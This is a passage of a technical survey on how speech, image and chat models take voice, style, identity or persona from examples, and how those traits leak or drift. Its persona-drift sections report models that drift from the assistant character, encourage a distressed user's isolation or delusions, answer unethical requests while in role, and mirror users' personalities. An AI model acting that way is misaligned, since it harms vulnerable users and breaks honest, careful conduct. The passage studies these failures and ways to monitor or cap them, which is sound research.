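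The third stage dealt with flat recordings directly. The researchers gave one copy of the model an expressive recording and another copy a flat one, then trained the second copy to match the first copy's probabilities for each speech token. As a result, users don't need to supply an expressive recording.

| After which stage | Emotion score | Speaker similarity, English | Prosody, rated by listeners (1–5) | Speaker similarity, rated by listeners (1–5) |
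|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | 0.72 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| Preferred readings | 66.8 | 0.55 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Rewards | 69.6 | 0.62 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Learning from expressive prompts | 81.2 | 0.59 | 3.95 | 3.80 |

The emotion score comes from an automatic benchmark and rose much more than the listeners' ratings of prosody. A direct comparison gives a better idea of the improvement. When both models worked from the same flat recording, listeners preferred the trained one by 67.4 to 25.7 percent. This test had 20 listeners and 3,360 comparisons, but only three speakers.

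The model also became less faithful to the speaker. The change in prosody could explain part of the drop in the automatic similarity score, but listeners noticed a loss too. The second stage shows the same trade-off. Without the prosody reward, speaker similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but the emotion score in a test on one speaker fell from 92.3 to 62.9.

The reward for prosody came from Gemini, which agreed with human listeners on 80.1 percent of pairs. That may be good enough for a narrator who should sound sad in sad passages. But if the grandmother always told her saddest stories in a flat voice, this training would probably replace her flat delivery with a more conventional one.

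## How a reference image sets style, and why its content leaks

To paint the couple's wedding photograph in the style of the harbour watercolour without adding masts, an image model has to separate the watercolour's style from its subject. How well it can do this depends partly on how the watercolour enters the model. An adapter can condense it into a short summary, the model can use shared attention to draw on its patches while generating the new picture, or the system can put its tokens in the context beside the prompt.

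### A summary with its own attention layer

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, originally took only text as its prompt. Its self-attention layers pass information between patches of the picture, and its cross-attention layers pass information from the prompt to those patches. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model also take a reference image, without changing any of the model's existing weights.

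Their adapter first passes the image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which turns the whole image into one vector. A small network expands this vector into four tokens. Beside each cross-attention layer that reads the prompt, the adapter adds another that reads these four tokens, and the model sums the two results:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(K')^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

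The queries $Q$ come from the picture in progress, $K$ and $V$ from the prompt, and $K'$ and $V'$ from the reference. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the reference, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. Training changes only the roughly 22 million new parameters.

Because softmax weights add up to one, every patch receives a full weighted average of the four image tokens, multiplied by $\lambda$, even if none of them is relevant to it. The four tokens also come from a single vector that describes both content and style, so no token carries the brushwork without the boats. Training doesn't encourage separating the two either. The model has to reproduce the same picture that the adapter summarises, so information about the boats helps as much as information about the brushwork.

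### Attention shared between two pictures

StyleAligned, which Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*, needs no training. The model generates the reference and the new picture side by side. In the self-attention layers, each patch of the new picture reads the patches of the reference as well as those of its own picture:

$$\mathrm{Attention}\left(\hat{Q}_t,\begin{bmatrix}K_r\\ \hat{K}_t\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}V_r\\ V_t\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

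Here $r$ marks the reference and $t$ the new picture. The hats mean that the method first gives the new picture's queries and keys the same average and spread as the reference's:

$$\hat{x}=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

where $x$ is a query or key matrix of the new picture, $y$ is the matching one from the reference, $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Without this adjustment the styles matched much less closely. Hertz and colleagues suspect that too little attention was reaching the reference. To use an existing painting, the method runs the denoising process in reverse to estimate the noise from which the model could have generated it. This estimate is sometimes wrong.

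Because one softmax covers both pictures, they compete for attention. Suppose that, for one patch, the exponentiated scores add up to $S$ for its own picture and $R$ for the reference. If something multiplies the reference's weight by $w$, the reference supplies this share of the result:

$$\text{share}=\frac{wR}{S+wR}$$

With $S=3$ and $R=1$, the reference's share is $1/4$, or 25 percent. Doubling the reference's weight raises its share to $2/5$, or 40 percent, and doubling the weight again raises the share to $4/7$, or about 57 percent. The extra weight applies to everything in the reference patches, so a patch that shows a mast in loose watercolour contributes more of both the mast and the watercolour style.

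Each patch of the new picture also takes most from the parts of the reference that resemble it. In a picture of a rhino based on one of a giraffe, Hertz and colleagues found that the rhino's body attended mainly to the giraffe's body and its background to the giraffe's background. This helps put the right texture in the right place, but it can also let content leak. When all the pictures in a set shared attention with one another, some unicorns came out green because a dinosaur in the same set was green. Sharing attention with only one reference picture reduced such leaks.

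Very famous paintings caused a more extreme failure. With Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the reference, the model could ignore the prompt and produce an almost identical picture. Hertz and colleagues think that the model's activations for such paintings are unusually large, so the reference takes most of the attention. They therefore multiply the reference's attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax exponentiates them. If two reference patches score 5 and 1, the first has about 55 times the weight of the second. Halving both scores reduces this to about seven times. The new picture then draws on the painting as a whole instead of copying the best-matching patches.

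### Reference tokens in the context

Newer models can use a reference image without an adapter or a special attention rule. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that converts the reference into tokens and appends them to the tokens of the new picture. Each token has a position $(t,h,w)$, where $h$ and $w$ are its vertical and horizontal coordinates in its image. The new picture has $t=0$ and the $i$th reference has $t=i$, so the model can distinguish the pictures without losing their layouts.

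The developers trained the model on millions of examples, each with a reference, an instruction and a result, so the instruction can determine which trait the model takes from the reference. The instruction "using this style" makes the model apply a painting's look to a new subject, while another instruction might make it put the bird from the reference in a bar. An adapter like Ye's has no such training in which traits to take.

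FLUX.2, the next model in the series, treats its input in a similar way. *CRAFT* (2026), which adapts a 9-billion-parameter version of it to particular subjects, writes the whole input as one sequence:

$$[P;\,N;\,R_1;\,\dots;\,R_K]$$

$P$ holds the tokens of the prompt, $N$ holds the noise that becomes the new picture, and $R_1$ to $R_K$ hold the tokens of the reference images. All of them pass through the same attention layers. Supplying reference images this way is the visual counterpart of putting demonstrations in a language model's prompt.

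### Why the subject comes with the style

In all these designs, the same numbers encode both what the painting shows and how the artist painted it, so strengthening or weakening the reference tends to affect both. Even a person can't always separate the two. For example, the thin dark strokes of the rigging are part of the boats, but they may also be what makes the watercolour's style recognisable.

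The usual test of style can also hide content leakage. Researchers often compare the new picture with the reference using DINO, a vision network, and treat higher similarity as a closer match in style. *Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2025) checked this by generating sets of pictures that showed the same object in deliberately different styles. Their average similarity was 0.326, not far below the 0.372 for StyleAligned's pictures of different objects in one style. A method can therefore raise its style score by copying objects from the reference.

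### Masking the features that match the subject

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tried to remove the subject from the image features before the model reads them. Their method uses the image vector $e_1$ and the vector $e_2$ of a text that names the unwanted subject, such as "boats". The similarity between the two is the sum of the products of their entries:

$$e_1\cdot e_2=\sum_i e_1^i\,e_2^i$$

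The entries with the largest products contribute most to the resemblance between the painting and the word. The method sorts the products into clusters, usually two, and sets the image entries in the highest cluster to zero. Here is an invented case with four entries:

| Entry | Painting | "Boats" | Product | Painting after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
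| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.2 |

Masking one entry lowers the sum from 0.73 to 0.01. If that entry also helped represent the blue washes, the method loses those too.

The researchers built a test from ten subjects and 21 styles, so they knew what each reference contained. They compared masking with several methods, including InstantStyle, which subtracts the text vector from the image vector, and StyleShot, which uses an encoder trained specifically on style. In the table, fidelity is the share of pictures that a classifier matched to the prompt rather than to the reference's subject. The last row shows how often people picked each method as the best of seven.

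| Measure | StyleAligned | InstantStyle | StyleShot | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage score (lower is better) | 0.720 | 0.596 | 0.543 | 0.478 |
| Fidelity to the prompt | 66.2% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| Style score | 0.244 | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| Preferred by people | 4.7% | 8.3% | 24.3% | 36.7% |

Masking leaked least, but InstantStyle had a higher style score. The style score is similarity to the reference minus the leakage score, so adding the leakage score back gives total similarity. This is about 0.75 for masking, 0.81 for StyleShot, 0.89 for InstantStyle and 0.96 for StyleAligned. The masked pictures resembled their references least, presumably in large part because they left out the unwanted subject, but these scores can't show whether that accounts for the whole difference.

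Varying the number of clusters shows more directly how masking reduces similarity to the reference. With fewer clusters, the method usually masks more entries. For references in a 3D-model style, going from five clusters to two raised similarity to the prompt from 0.188 to 0.213 and lowered similarity to the reference from 0.487 to 0.474. For Baroque paintings, the same change raised similarity to the prompt only from 0.252 to 0.257 and lowered similarity to the reference from 0.411 to 0.384. The trade-off is much worse for the Baroque paintings, perhaps because their figures are harder to separate from their style.

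Zhu and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping only the entries that the method normally removes. Almost no style remained in the pictures they show. This suggests that the method removes mostly subject matter, though a few examples can't rule out a modest loss of style.

### Finding the leaked patches

Only-Style leaves the image features alone unless the subject actually leaks. It builds on StyleAligned and works in three steps:

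1. While generating the reference, it finds the patches that respond most to the name of the subject, such as "boat".
2. It generates the new picture halfway and compares each patch with the average features of both subjects. A patch counts as leaked if it resembles the boat more than the bride by a set margin.
3. If any patch has leaked, it turns down the boat's patches in the reference. It uses a binary search to find the highest setting at which no leak remains, then generates the finished picture.

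Turning down a patch means multiplying its key by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{K}_r=(1-M)\odot K_r+\alpha\,M\odot K_r$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the subject's patches and 0 elsewhere. The method multiplies the subject patches' attention scores by $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the boat's patches would all score zero, but since $e^0=1$, they would still get equal, nonzero weights. The method therefore averages the boat's colours and textures, which may be why it preserves much of the style.

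Aravanis and colleagues tested it on 100 styles with four objects each. They used a vision-language model to check whether each picture contained features of the reference's subject, the whole subject, or the object requested in the prompt. The column for pictures made without a reference is a baseline, because nothing can leak into them.

| Measure | No reference | StyleAligned | Only-Style |
|---|---|---|---|
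| Similarity to the name of the reference's subject | 0.210 | 0.231 | 0.215 |
| Pictures with features of that subject | 29.7% | 53.0% | 31.7% |
| Pictures with that subject | 16.7% | 41.7% | 17.0% |
| Pictures without the requested object | 3.7% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| Similarity to the reference image | 0.225 | 0.372 | 0.345 |

The baseline of 29.7 percent shows that the judge often reports leaks that can't have happened. Some objects, such as a fork and a knife, also appear together naturally. StyleAligned's leakage rate was 23 percentage points above this baseline and Only-Style's was two points above it, so Only-Style removed nearly all the detectable leakage.

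Only-Style loses some of the reference's style, as the last row shows. StyleAligned raised similarity to the reference by 0.147 over the baseline, and Only-Style kept 0.120 of that gain, or about four fifths. The real loss of style is probably smaller than a fifth, because the same measure rewards leaked content. But the detector sometimes mistakes a stylistic feature for part of the subject, and the method then reduces the reference's influence when it shouldn't.

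Applying a fixed $\alpha=0.5$ to all pictures gave about the same leakage (0.214) but lower consistency with the reference, because it also weakened pictures that had no leak. Turning down the whole reference instead of just the subject's patches often ruined the style, and sometimes the picture's structure too.

In 800 comparisons between Only-Style and StyleAligned, people preferred Only-Style 357 times and StyleAligned 137 times, and were undecided in the rest. Many of the undecided cases involved identical pictures, since Only-Style changes nothing when it finds no leak. People judged style, fit to the prompt and quality together, so these votes don't isolate style. The search is also slow. It takes 106 seconds for a pair of pictures, compared with 29 for StyleAligned.

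### Whether leakage and style have to rise together

*CLeaR* (2026) provides a larger, independent test of the masking method. It compared nine methods on 2,920 combinations of a style image and a prompt, and the table shows six of the methods. A vision network trained to compare styles produced the style score, and an AI judge rated how free the pictures were of content from the reference.

| Method | Style score | Similarity to the reference's content | Freedom from leaks (1–5) |
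|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Distillation | 0.630 | 0.322 | 1.84 |
| InstantStyle | 0.492 | 0.263 | 2.75 |
| Masking | 0.416 | 0.197 | 3.45 |
| StyleAligned | 0.206 | 0.177 | 3.85 |
| StyleShot | 0.505 | 0.172 | 3.72 |
| CLeaR | 0.682 | 0.066 | 4.16 |

Each method in the first four rows transfers less style than the one above it but also leaks less. Masking again leaked less than InstantStyle, but its style score was 15 percent lower. This is evidence against Zhu and colleagues' claim that masking avoids leaks without degrading style.

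StyleAligned leaked the most content in Zhu's test but relatively little in this one. *CLeaR* suggests that StyleAligned relies on the prompt to name the style, and the prompts in this test did not. If the method hardly copies the reference at all, its low leakage is weak evidence that it can keep the reference's content out.

StyleShot and CLeaR show that a method can improve on both measures. CLeaR's method starts with a description of what the painting shows, which an image model uses to draw the same content. Vision networks then turn the painting and the drawing into vectors. The method removes the drawing's direction from the painting's vector, much as Yang and Hansen removed accent directions from speaker vectors.

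It does this in five networks and searches for one image whose vectors match all five results. This image, ideally brushstrokes without objects, replaces the painting as the reference. Some of the five networks are also used to compute the scores, which gives the method an advantage in the comparison, but tests with other networks showed the same trend.

The description determines what the method treats as content. For a starry landscape with a tree and a church steeple, omitting "tree" from the description made the tree reappear, while the steeple stayed absent. With no description, many objects remained. The couple could therefore keep the rigging as part of the style by not mentioning it. A fixed definition of style would not allow that.

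Other recent methods target different sources of leakage. *CleanStyle* (2026) traces it to the tail components of a style vector, which account for the least of its variation, and filters them out. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) changes which of the adapter's layers read the reference, and at which denoising steps. *SafeStyle* (2026) preserves informative features that carry both style and content, then limits how strongly the reference can affect the picture. In a test where the references and prompts had unrelated subjects, it leaked in only 0.8 percent of cases.

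*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) addresses the loss of style during training. Its method first trains a path that suppresses content, then freezes it and trains corrections from the full reference to restore what the suppression removed. A similar method would suit the rigging, since the model could learn the broad style without the boats before adding the fine strokes.

Style can also come from several pictures. *StyleComposer* (2026) takes colour, texture and structure from separate references. For texture, it adds the reference's keys and values to the new picture's attention, much as StyleAligned does. For structure, it replaces the new picture's queries with the reference's, because queries determine what each patch attends to. For colour, it only shifts the overall distribution of colours towards the reference's, which carries over no shapes. A couple who want only the harbour's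 palette could use the colour method alone, with little risk of masts appearing in the new picture.

### Separate routes for style and identity in FLUX.2

Those methods impose a separation from outside. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) asked whether FLUX.2 already separates style from identity when everything shares the same attention layers. They ran 2,875 edits in which the instruction never named the reference's colour, style or person, so these could come only from the reference image.

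The first experiment blocked attention between parts of the sequence. Information from the reference could reach the new picture directly, or through prompt tokens that attend to the reference and that the new picture then attends to. The table shows how often blocking each route destroyed the trait, according to an AI judge.

| Blocked route | Colour lost | Style lost | Person's identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
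| Reference to prompt tokens | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Reference to new picture | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |

Colour and style travelled mainly through the prompt tokens, while identity depended more on the direct route. When the prompt route was blocked, the judge found identity lost in nearly half the pictures, although the researchers write that blocking it barely changes identity. Some of those faces may have been lost even without blocking, but the table has no unblocked baseline for comparison.

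In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers ran two edits with the same instruction but different references, and copied the prompt tokens' activations from the first run into the second. The second picture took on the first reference's colour in 92.0 percent of cases and its style in 87.6 percent, but the person's identity in only 0.7 percent. The prompt tokens therefore carry enough information to set a style but not to reproduce a particular face.

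Most of this information about the reference is in the padding, the empty tokens that bring a short prompt up to a standard length. Copying only the padding transferred style in 82.0 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for the instruction tokens.

Ge and colleagues also located where in the network this happens. Style had reached the prompt tokens by the eighth block of layers, and colour reached them much later. They then blocked the direct route throughout these early blocks and removed the reference afterwards. The cartoon style or colour still appeared in the examples they show. When they removed the reference too early, the trait did not appear.

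This suggests a simple way to reduce leakage in such a model by letting the reference reach the prompt tokens but blocking its direct route to the picture. But the prompt tokens also carry content. When the researchers generated pictures from these tokens alone, 69 to 77 percent of the results for adding and removing objects showed something distinctive from the reference, such as a parking garage or a cockpit. Blocking the direct route should keep out the particular boats in the watercolour, but the prompt tokens could still carry the idea of a harbour, and the model might draw new boats.

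The styles in this experiment were also fairly coarse. They came from 18 pairs of a drawn character and a real person or animal, and much of the test was whether the result looked drawn or real, a difference that is easy to describe in words. An individual painter's brushwork may be more like a face, with details that words capture poorly, and could depend more on the direct route. The results cover only FLUX.2, although Qwen-Image-Edit has a comparable division by design, with one encoder for the reference's meaning and another for its exact appearance.

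*Salvation Lies Within* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StyleForge, a system that turns a reference image's style into a text prompt. A vision-language model describes the reference, putting brushwork, colour and light into the prompt, giving composition only a weak influence, and leaving out subjects. It also records where each colour belongs, so that a small orange highlight doesn't become an orange wall. An image model then follows this description without seeing the painting, so it can't copy the exact masts, but it also can't reproduce nuances that the description misses. In the paper's tests, StyleForge's quality scores were up to 29.47 percent higher than those of the strongest rival.

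### Keeping the person and changing the style

A subject reference has the opposite goal, so the model should take the couple's faces from their photograph and discard its photographic look. Many of the same mechanisms work here, but the information has to be much more exact, because the bride's face must be her own, whereas any soft wash can serve as a watercolour sky.

*Directing the Narrative* (2026) uses shared attention to keep a character the same across the pictures of a story. As in StyleAligned, the new picture attends to the patches of the reference images. It uses its own text but only the references' visual tokens, so the other scenes' descriptions don't interfere. The paper avoids CLIP summaries because they compress the image too much to preserve identity. Fine-tuning then trains the model to retrieve the character's features. Shared attention can therefore copy style or identity,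 depending on the training and on how the method adjusts the attention scores.

A subject reference can leak its original style along with the person or object. Hertz and colleagues combined StyleAligned with a model fine-tuned on a few photographs of a particular object, then asked for that object in new styles. Some objects, such as a backpack, still looked like photographs while the rest of the picture changed. The equivalent failure in a watercolour of a wedding would be two faces that still look like photographs.

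Current models can be better at keeping a character than at copying a style, or the reverse. Batifol and colleagues tested FLUX.1 Kontext separately on 193 character references and 63 style references. People ranked it first for keeping characters and second for copying styles, behind Gen-4 References. The rankings date from mid-2025, but separate tests are still useful because a single score for "following the reference" would hide the difference.

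For character references, the researchers also used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after an edit. These scores are harder to interpret when the style changes. A good watercolour likeness may lack the fine detail that a network trained on photographs relies on, so a low score could mean that the edit lost the character's identity or just that it successfully changed the style. Speaker-similarity scores have the same weakness when a cloned voice changes its delivery.

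*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence that one group of attention heads determines which object the model draws, while another mainly connects the patches into a coherent picture. The researchers tested the roughly 270 heads with the most influence on the object, which were spread over 60 blocks. Changing only the early heads switched the object cleanly, changing only the middle ones did almost nothing, and changing only the late ones switched it but visibly distorted the picture. The pictures came from text prompts, and "identity" in the study means the kind of object, such as a cat instead of a dog. The study therefore doesn't identify heads for a particular face, or heads for style like those that Izawa and colleagues found in language models.

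The couple's request needs both kinds of reference, the photograph for their faces and the watercolour for the style. If FLUX.2 handles two references as it handles one, the faces should pass directly from the photograph, while the style passes through the prompt tokens. But those tokens would receive information from both images, and could pick up the photograph's realism along with the watercolour's washes. Ge and colleagues tested only one reference at a time, so it is unclear which style the model would use, or how much it would help to specify which image supplies which trait.

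## How long the trait lasts

The grandmother's cloned voice can change mid-chapter, the lighthouse keeper can mellow over a long conversation, and the bride's face can look a little less like hers each time the couple edit the watercolour. An example can also drop out of the context.

### Within one recording

In *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, Lim, Woo and Kim (2026) gave three speech models the opening seconds of 281 long audiobook recordings and had them read the rest of the text. Two of the models, Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-TTS, were trained on long speech. The third, VoXtream2, was trained on 50-second clips and starts speaking before it has received the whole text. The table shows how similar the speech was to the voice prompt at three points.

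| Speech | First 30 seconds | 90 to 120 seconds | 180 to 210 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.780 | 0.644 | 0.560 |
| MOSS-TTS | 0.757 | 0.698 | 0.679 |
| VoXtream2 | 0.734 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| VoXtream2, modified | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

Qwen3-TTS lost the most similarity but still got fewer than 2 percent of the words wrong at the end, so someone who checked only the transcript would miss the change. Real speech also scored slightly lower as it went on. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) also found that similarity between two-second pieces of speech fell over time in every system and in the real recordings. Part of any measured fall therefore comes from the method. For Qwen3-TTS this part is small, since its fall of 0.220 is almost ten times the fall of 0.023 in real speech.

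How long a voice lasts also depends on how the system uses the voice prompt. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with up to about an hour of speech. When the model continued the prompt recording, voice similarity on the longest texts stayed close to that on shorter ones for more than 30 minutes. In the model's clone mode, similarity on the longest texts fell below that on shorter ones after only a few minutes. *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) reports no drift from start to finish in its own system, which generates long texts in chunks and carries information from one chunk to the next.

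VoXtream2 always keeps the voice prompt but discards its older speech when its memory is full. This doesn't seem to cause the drift, because similarity fell more slowly with a smaller memory (by 0.054 per 100 seconds instead of 0.082), even though the model discarded speech more often. Lim and colleagues suspected that the model's own speech was outweighing the prompt, since the speech accumulates while the prompt stays the same length. They therefore added a constant $b$ to the prompt's attention scores, which multiplies the prompt's weight by $e^b$ before normalization. They set $b=1.5$, which makes the weight about 4.5 times as large, so a prompt that had 20 percent of the attention would get 53 percent.

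A smaller memory alone raised average similarity from 0.659 to 0.683, and the extra attention raised it to 0.759. Listeners rated the speech as equally natural before and after. The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because more attention to the prompt might improve the match no matter what caused the drift. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead addressed the problem in training, by rewarding the model for continuing to sound like the speaker.

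A long audiobook needs an automatic check for changes in the speaker's voice. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, split each clip into three segments and measured how similar the first was to the second and the second to the third. They gave both scores to a language model and asked whether the speaker had changed. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 90.7 percent, which combines the share of changes it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. A fixed similarity cut-off of 0.90 scored 61.7 percent. The paper lists a cut-off of 0.96 for GPT-4o, so some of its advantage may come from a better threshold rather than from its reasoning.

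The 128 test clips contained no natural drift. The researchers created the voice changes by joining or cross-fading two speakers, and made the unchanged clips harder by altering the speed or adding noise. So the experiment tests how well the method detects a change, not how often speech models produce one. Comparing only neighbouring segments could also miss a voice that changes as slowly as Qwen3-TTS's does. For the audiobook, comparing every segment with the grandmother's original recording would be safer.

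### Measuring drift from the default assistant

A chat model can drift even when no one has given it a character, because it already has one, the default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a measure of how far a model has moved from that character. They chose 275 roles, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

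They also collected answers to the same questions from the ordinary assistant. The axis is the assistant's average minus the average of the role vectors:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the vector for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that the model took on fully. In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, the assistant is at (3, 1) and three roles are at (0, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The average of the role vectors is (0, 1), so the axis is (3, 0) and only the first number affects an answer's position along it. An answer at (2, 5) is therefore closer to the assistant on this axis than one at (−1, 5).

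This direction is close to the one along which the roles differ most from one another. It is therefore more than an artefact of the subtraction, which would give some direction for any two groups of answers. The cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models tested (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Evaluators and consultants are near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

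Lu and colleagues then had three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The tested models, which had no system prompt, stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. In some case studies, the drifting model encouraged a distressed user's isolation or delusions. The researchers could prevent this with activation capping, which stops the model's activations from moving too far along the axis.

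### Whether a conversation builds momentum

This drift could occur because each step away from the assistant makes the next one easier, or because users keep writing the same kind of message. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into vectors and used them to predict the model's position on the axis in its next answer. The messages explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

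The low second figure may look odd, but a message can determine where the model ends up without revealing where it started. Suppose the model has no momentum, so that its position depends only on the latest message and some random noise. If the messages explain a share $r$ of the variation in position, and the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of $\rho$, the latest message should explain this share of the variation in the change:

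$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{r(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-r\rho)}$$

With $r=0.65$, this is about 0.33 if neighbouring messages are unrelated and 0.10 if $\rho$ is 0.55, as it might be when a user stays on one subject. A model without momentum could therefore produce both reported figures, but so might a model with some momentum. The regression did not include the previous position as a predictor, which would have tested for momentum more directly.

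One case study also suggests that the model can easily return to the assistant persona. Told to be a broker of insider information, Qwen moved far from that persona. Questions about its background kept it there, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually brought it back. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

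*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found more carry-over from turn to turn. The paper measured this by adding the probability that a behaviour, such as a refusal, recurs after a response containing it to the probability that it stays absent after a response without it. The total is 1 if earlier responses have no influence. The sum averaged 1.31 over six datasets, with about 1.6 for refusals and 1.1 for factual errors. On one refusal test, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after an answer.

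However, the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. A model with no memory of the conversation would also tend to refuse two similar harmful requests in a row, so part of the 1.31 probably comes from the questions. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the topics, but that would be expected under either explanation.

### How long an assigned character holds

A different problem is that a model playing the grumpy lighthouse keeper can drift towards the assistant's character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for help with practical things like recipes and travel plans in others. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points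 and asked the same test questions at each point.

The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined as the conversations went on, and declined more in the practical ones. Their answers to personality questions moved towards those of the same model without a persona. The characters also became less willing to answer harmful requests. The description of the character was in the system prompt throughout, and no conversation filled more than three quarters of the model's context window, so the description had not been cut off.

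The latest message alone can't explain these results. The test questions were the same after 10 rounds as after 100, so the earlier conversation must have changed the answers. Practical requests seem to make a model act more like the assistant in both this experiment and Lu's, but the characters also faded somewhat when the user talked only about them.

A common explanation for persona drift is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The explanation for VoXtream2 is much the same, but the evidence here is less direct. Those personas also came from instructions, so the results may not carry over to personas set by sample replies.

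Fine-tuning seems to make personas more stable. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify which participant a turn belonged to. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for personas given only in a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned personas were more stable in 12 of 18 comparisons.

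### When the user becomes the exemplar

A user can influence the model's manner without asking for a character. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic ones. The model took on the user's style without being told to. Its activations in conversations with opposite kinds of user differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the difference was statistically significant for 54 to 94 percent of topics. An independent AI judge also found differences in the text, so the activations reflected more than the user's tone.

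With neutral users, the subject of the conversation explained 53 to 64 percent of the variation in the model's personality, and creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. A visitor who chats cheerfully with the lighthouse keeper may be giving the model examples of cheerfulness that compete with the keeper's grumpy sample replies. The study covers a single model and doesn't establish whether the mirrored style would remain if the user's mood changed.

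### The same character in different tasks

A character can also change when the task does. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas to five models and had them answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. A judge recorded which trait each answer expressed, and the researchers scored consistency by entropy:

$$H=-\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

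$P(x)$ is the share of answers that express trait $x$, and $|X|$ is the number of possible traits. A score of 0 means that every answer expresses the same trait, and 1 means that the answers are split evenly among the possible traits. For a yes-or-no trait, a score of 0.40 means that about 92 percent of the answers are the same.

The models were most consistent when told to be happy or sad, scoring 0.00 to 0.26, where lower is more consistent. Occupations scored 0.21 to 0.42, personality traits 0.25 to 0.42 and political views 0.36 to 0.70. The political scores are high partly because the researchers counted neutral answers as inconsistent, and an answer about free time or music often gives no hint of politics. Models were also worse at being antagonistic or careless, probably because their training favours socially desirable answers. A grumpy keeper may therefore be harder to sustain than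 a kind one.

### Across repeated edits

Image editors usually receive only the latest picture, so each edit starts with the errors of earlier edits. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) demonstrated this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* by repeatedly telling models to "make everything unchanged". The pictures changed anyway, and the errors built up. Since the instruction asked for no change, the models themselves must have caused the errors.

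The researchers also built a test of 100 sessions, each with ten real edits, and had GPT-4o judge the results. They counted a picture as collapsed once it was visibly degraded two turns in a row.

| Model | All ten edits succeeded | Picture collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 1% | 69% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3% | 55% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 12% | 25% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 15% | 61% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91% | 0% |
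| GPT-Image-2 | 96% | 0% |

The best commercial models have nearly solved the problem by this measure, but the judge compared each picture with the previous one, so a face could change slightly at every step and still pass. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) instead compared faces with the person's original photographs. After four edits, similarity fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 for GPT-Image-2 and from 0.65 to 0.5 for NB2, another commercial model.

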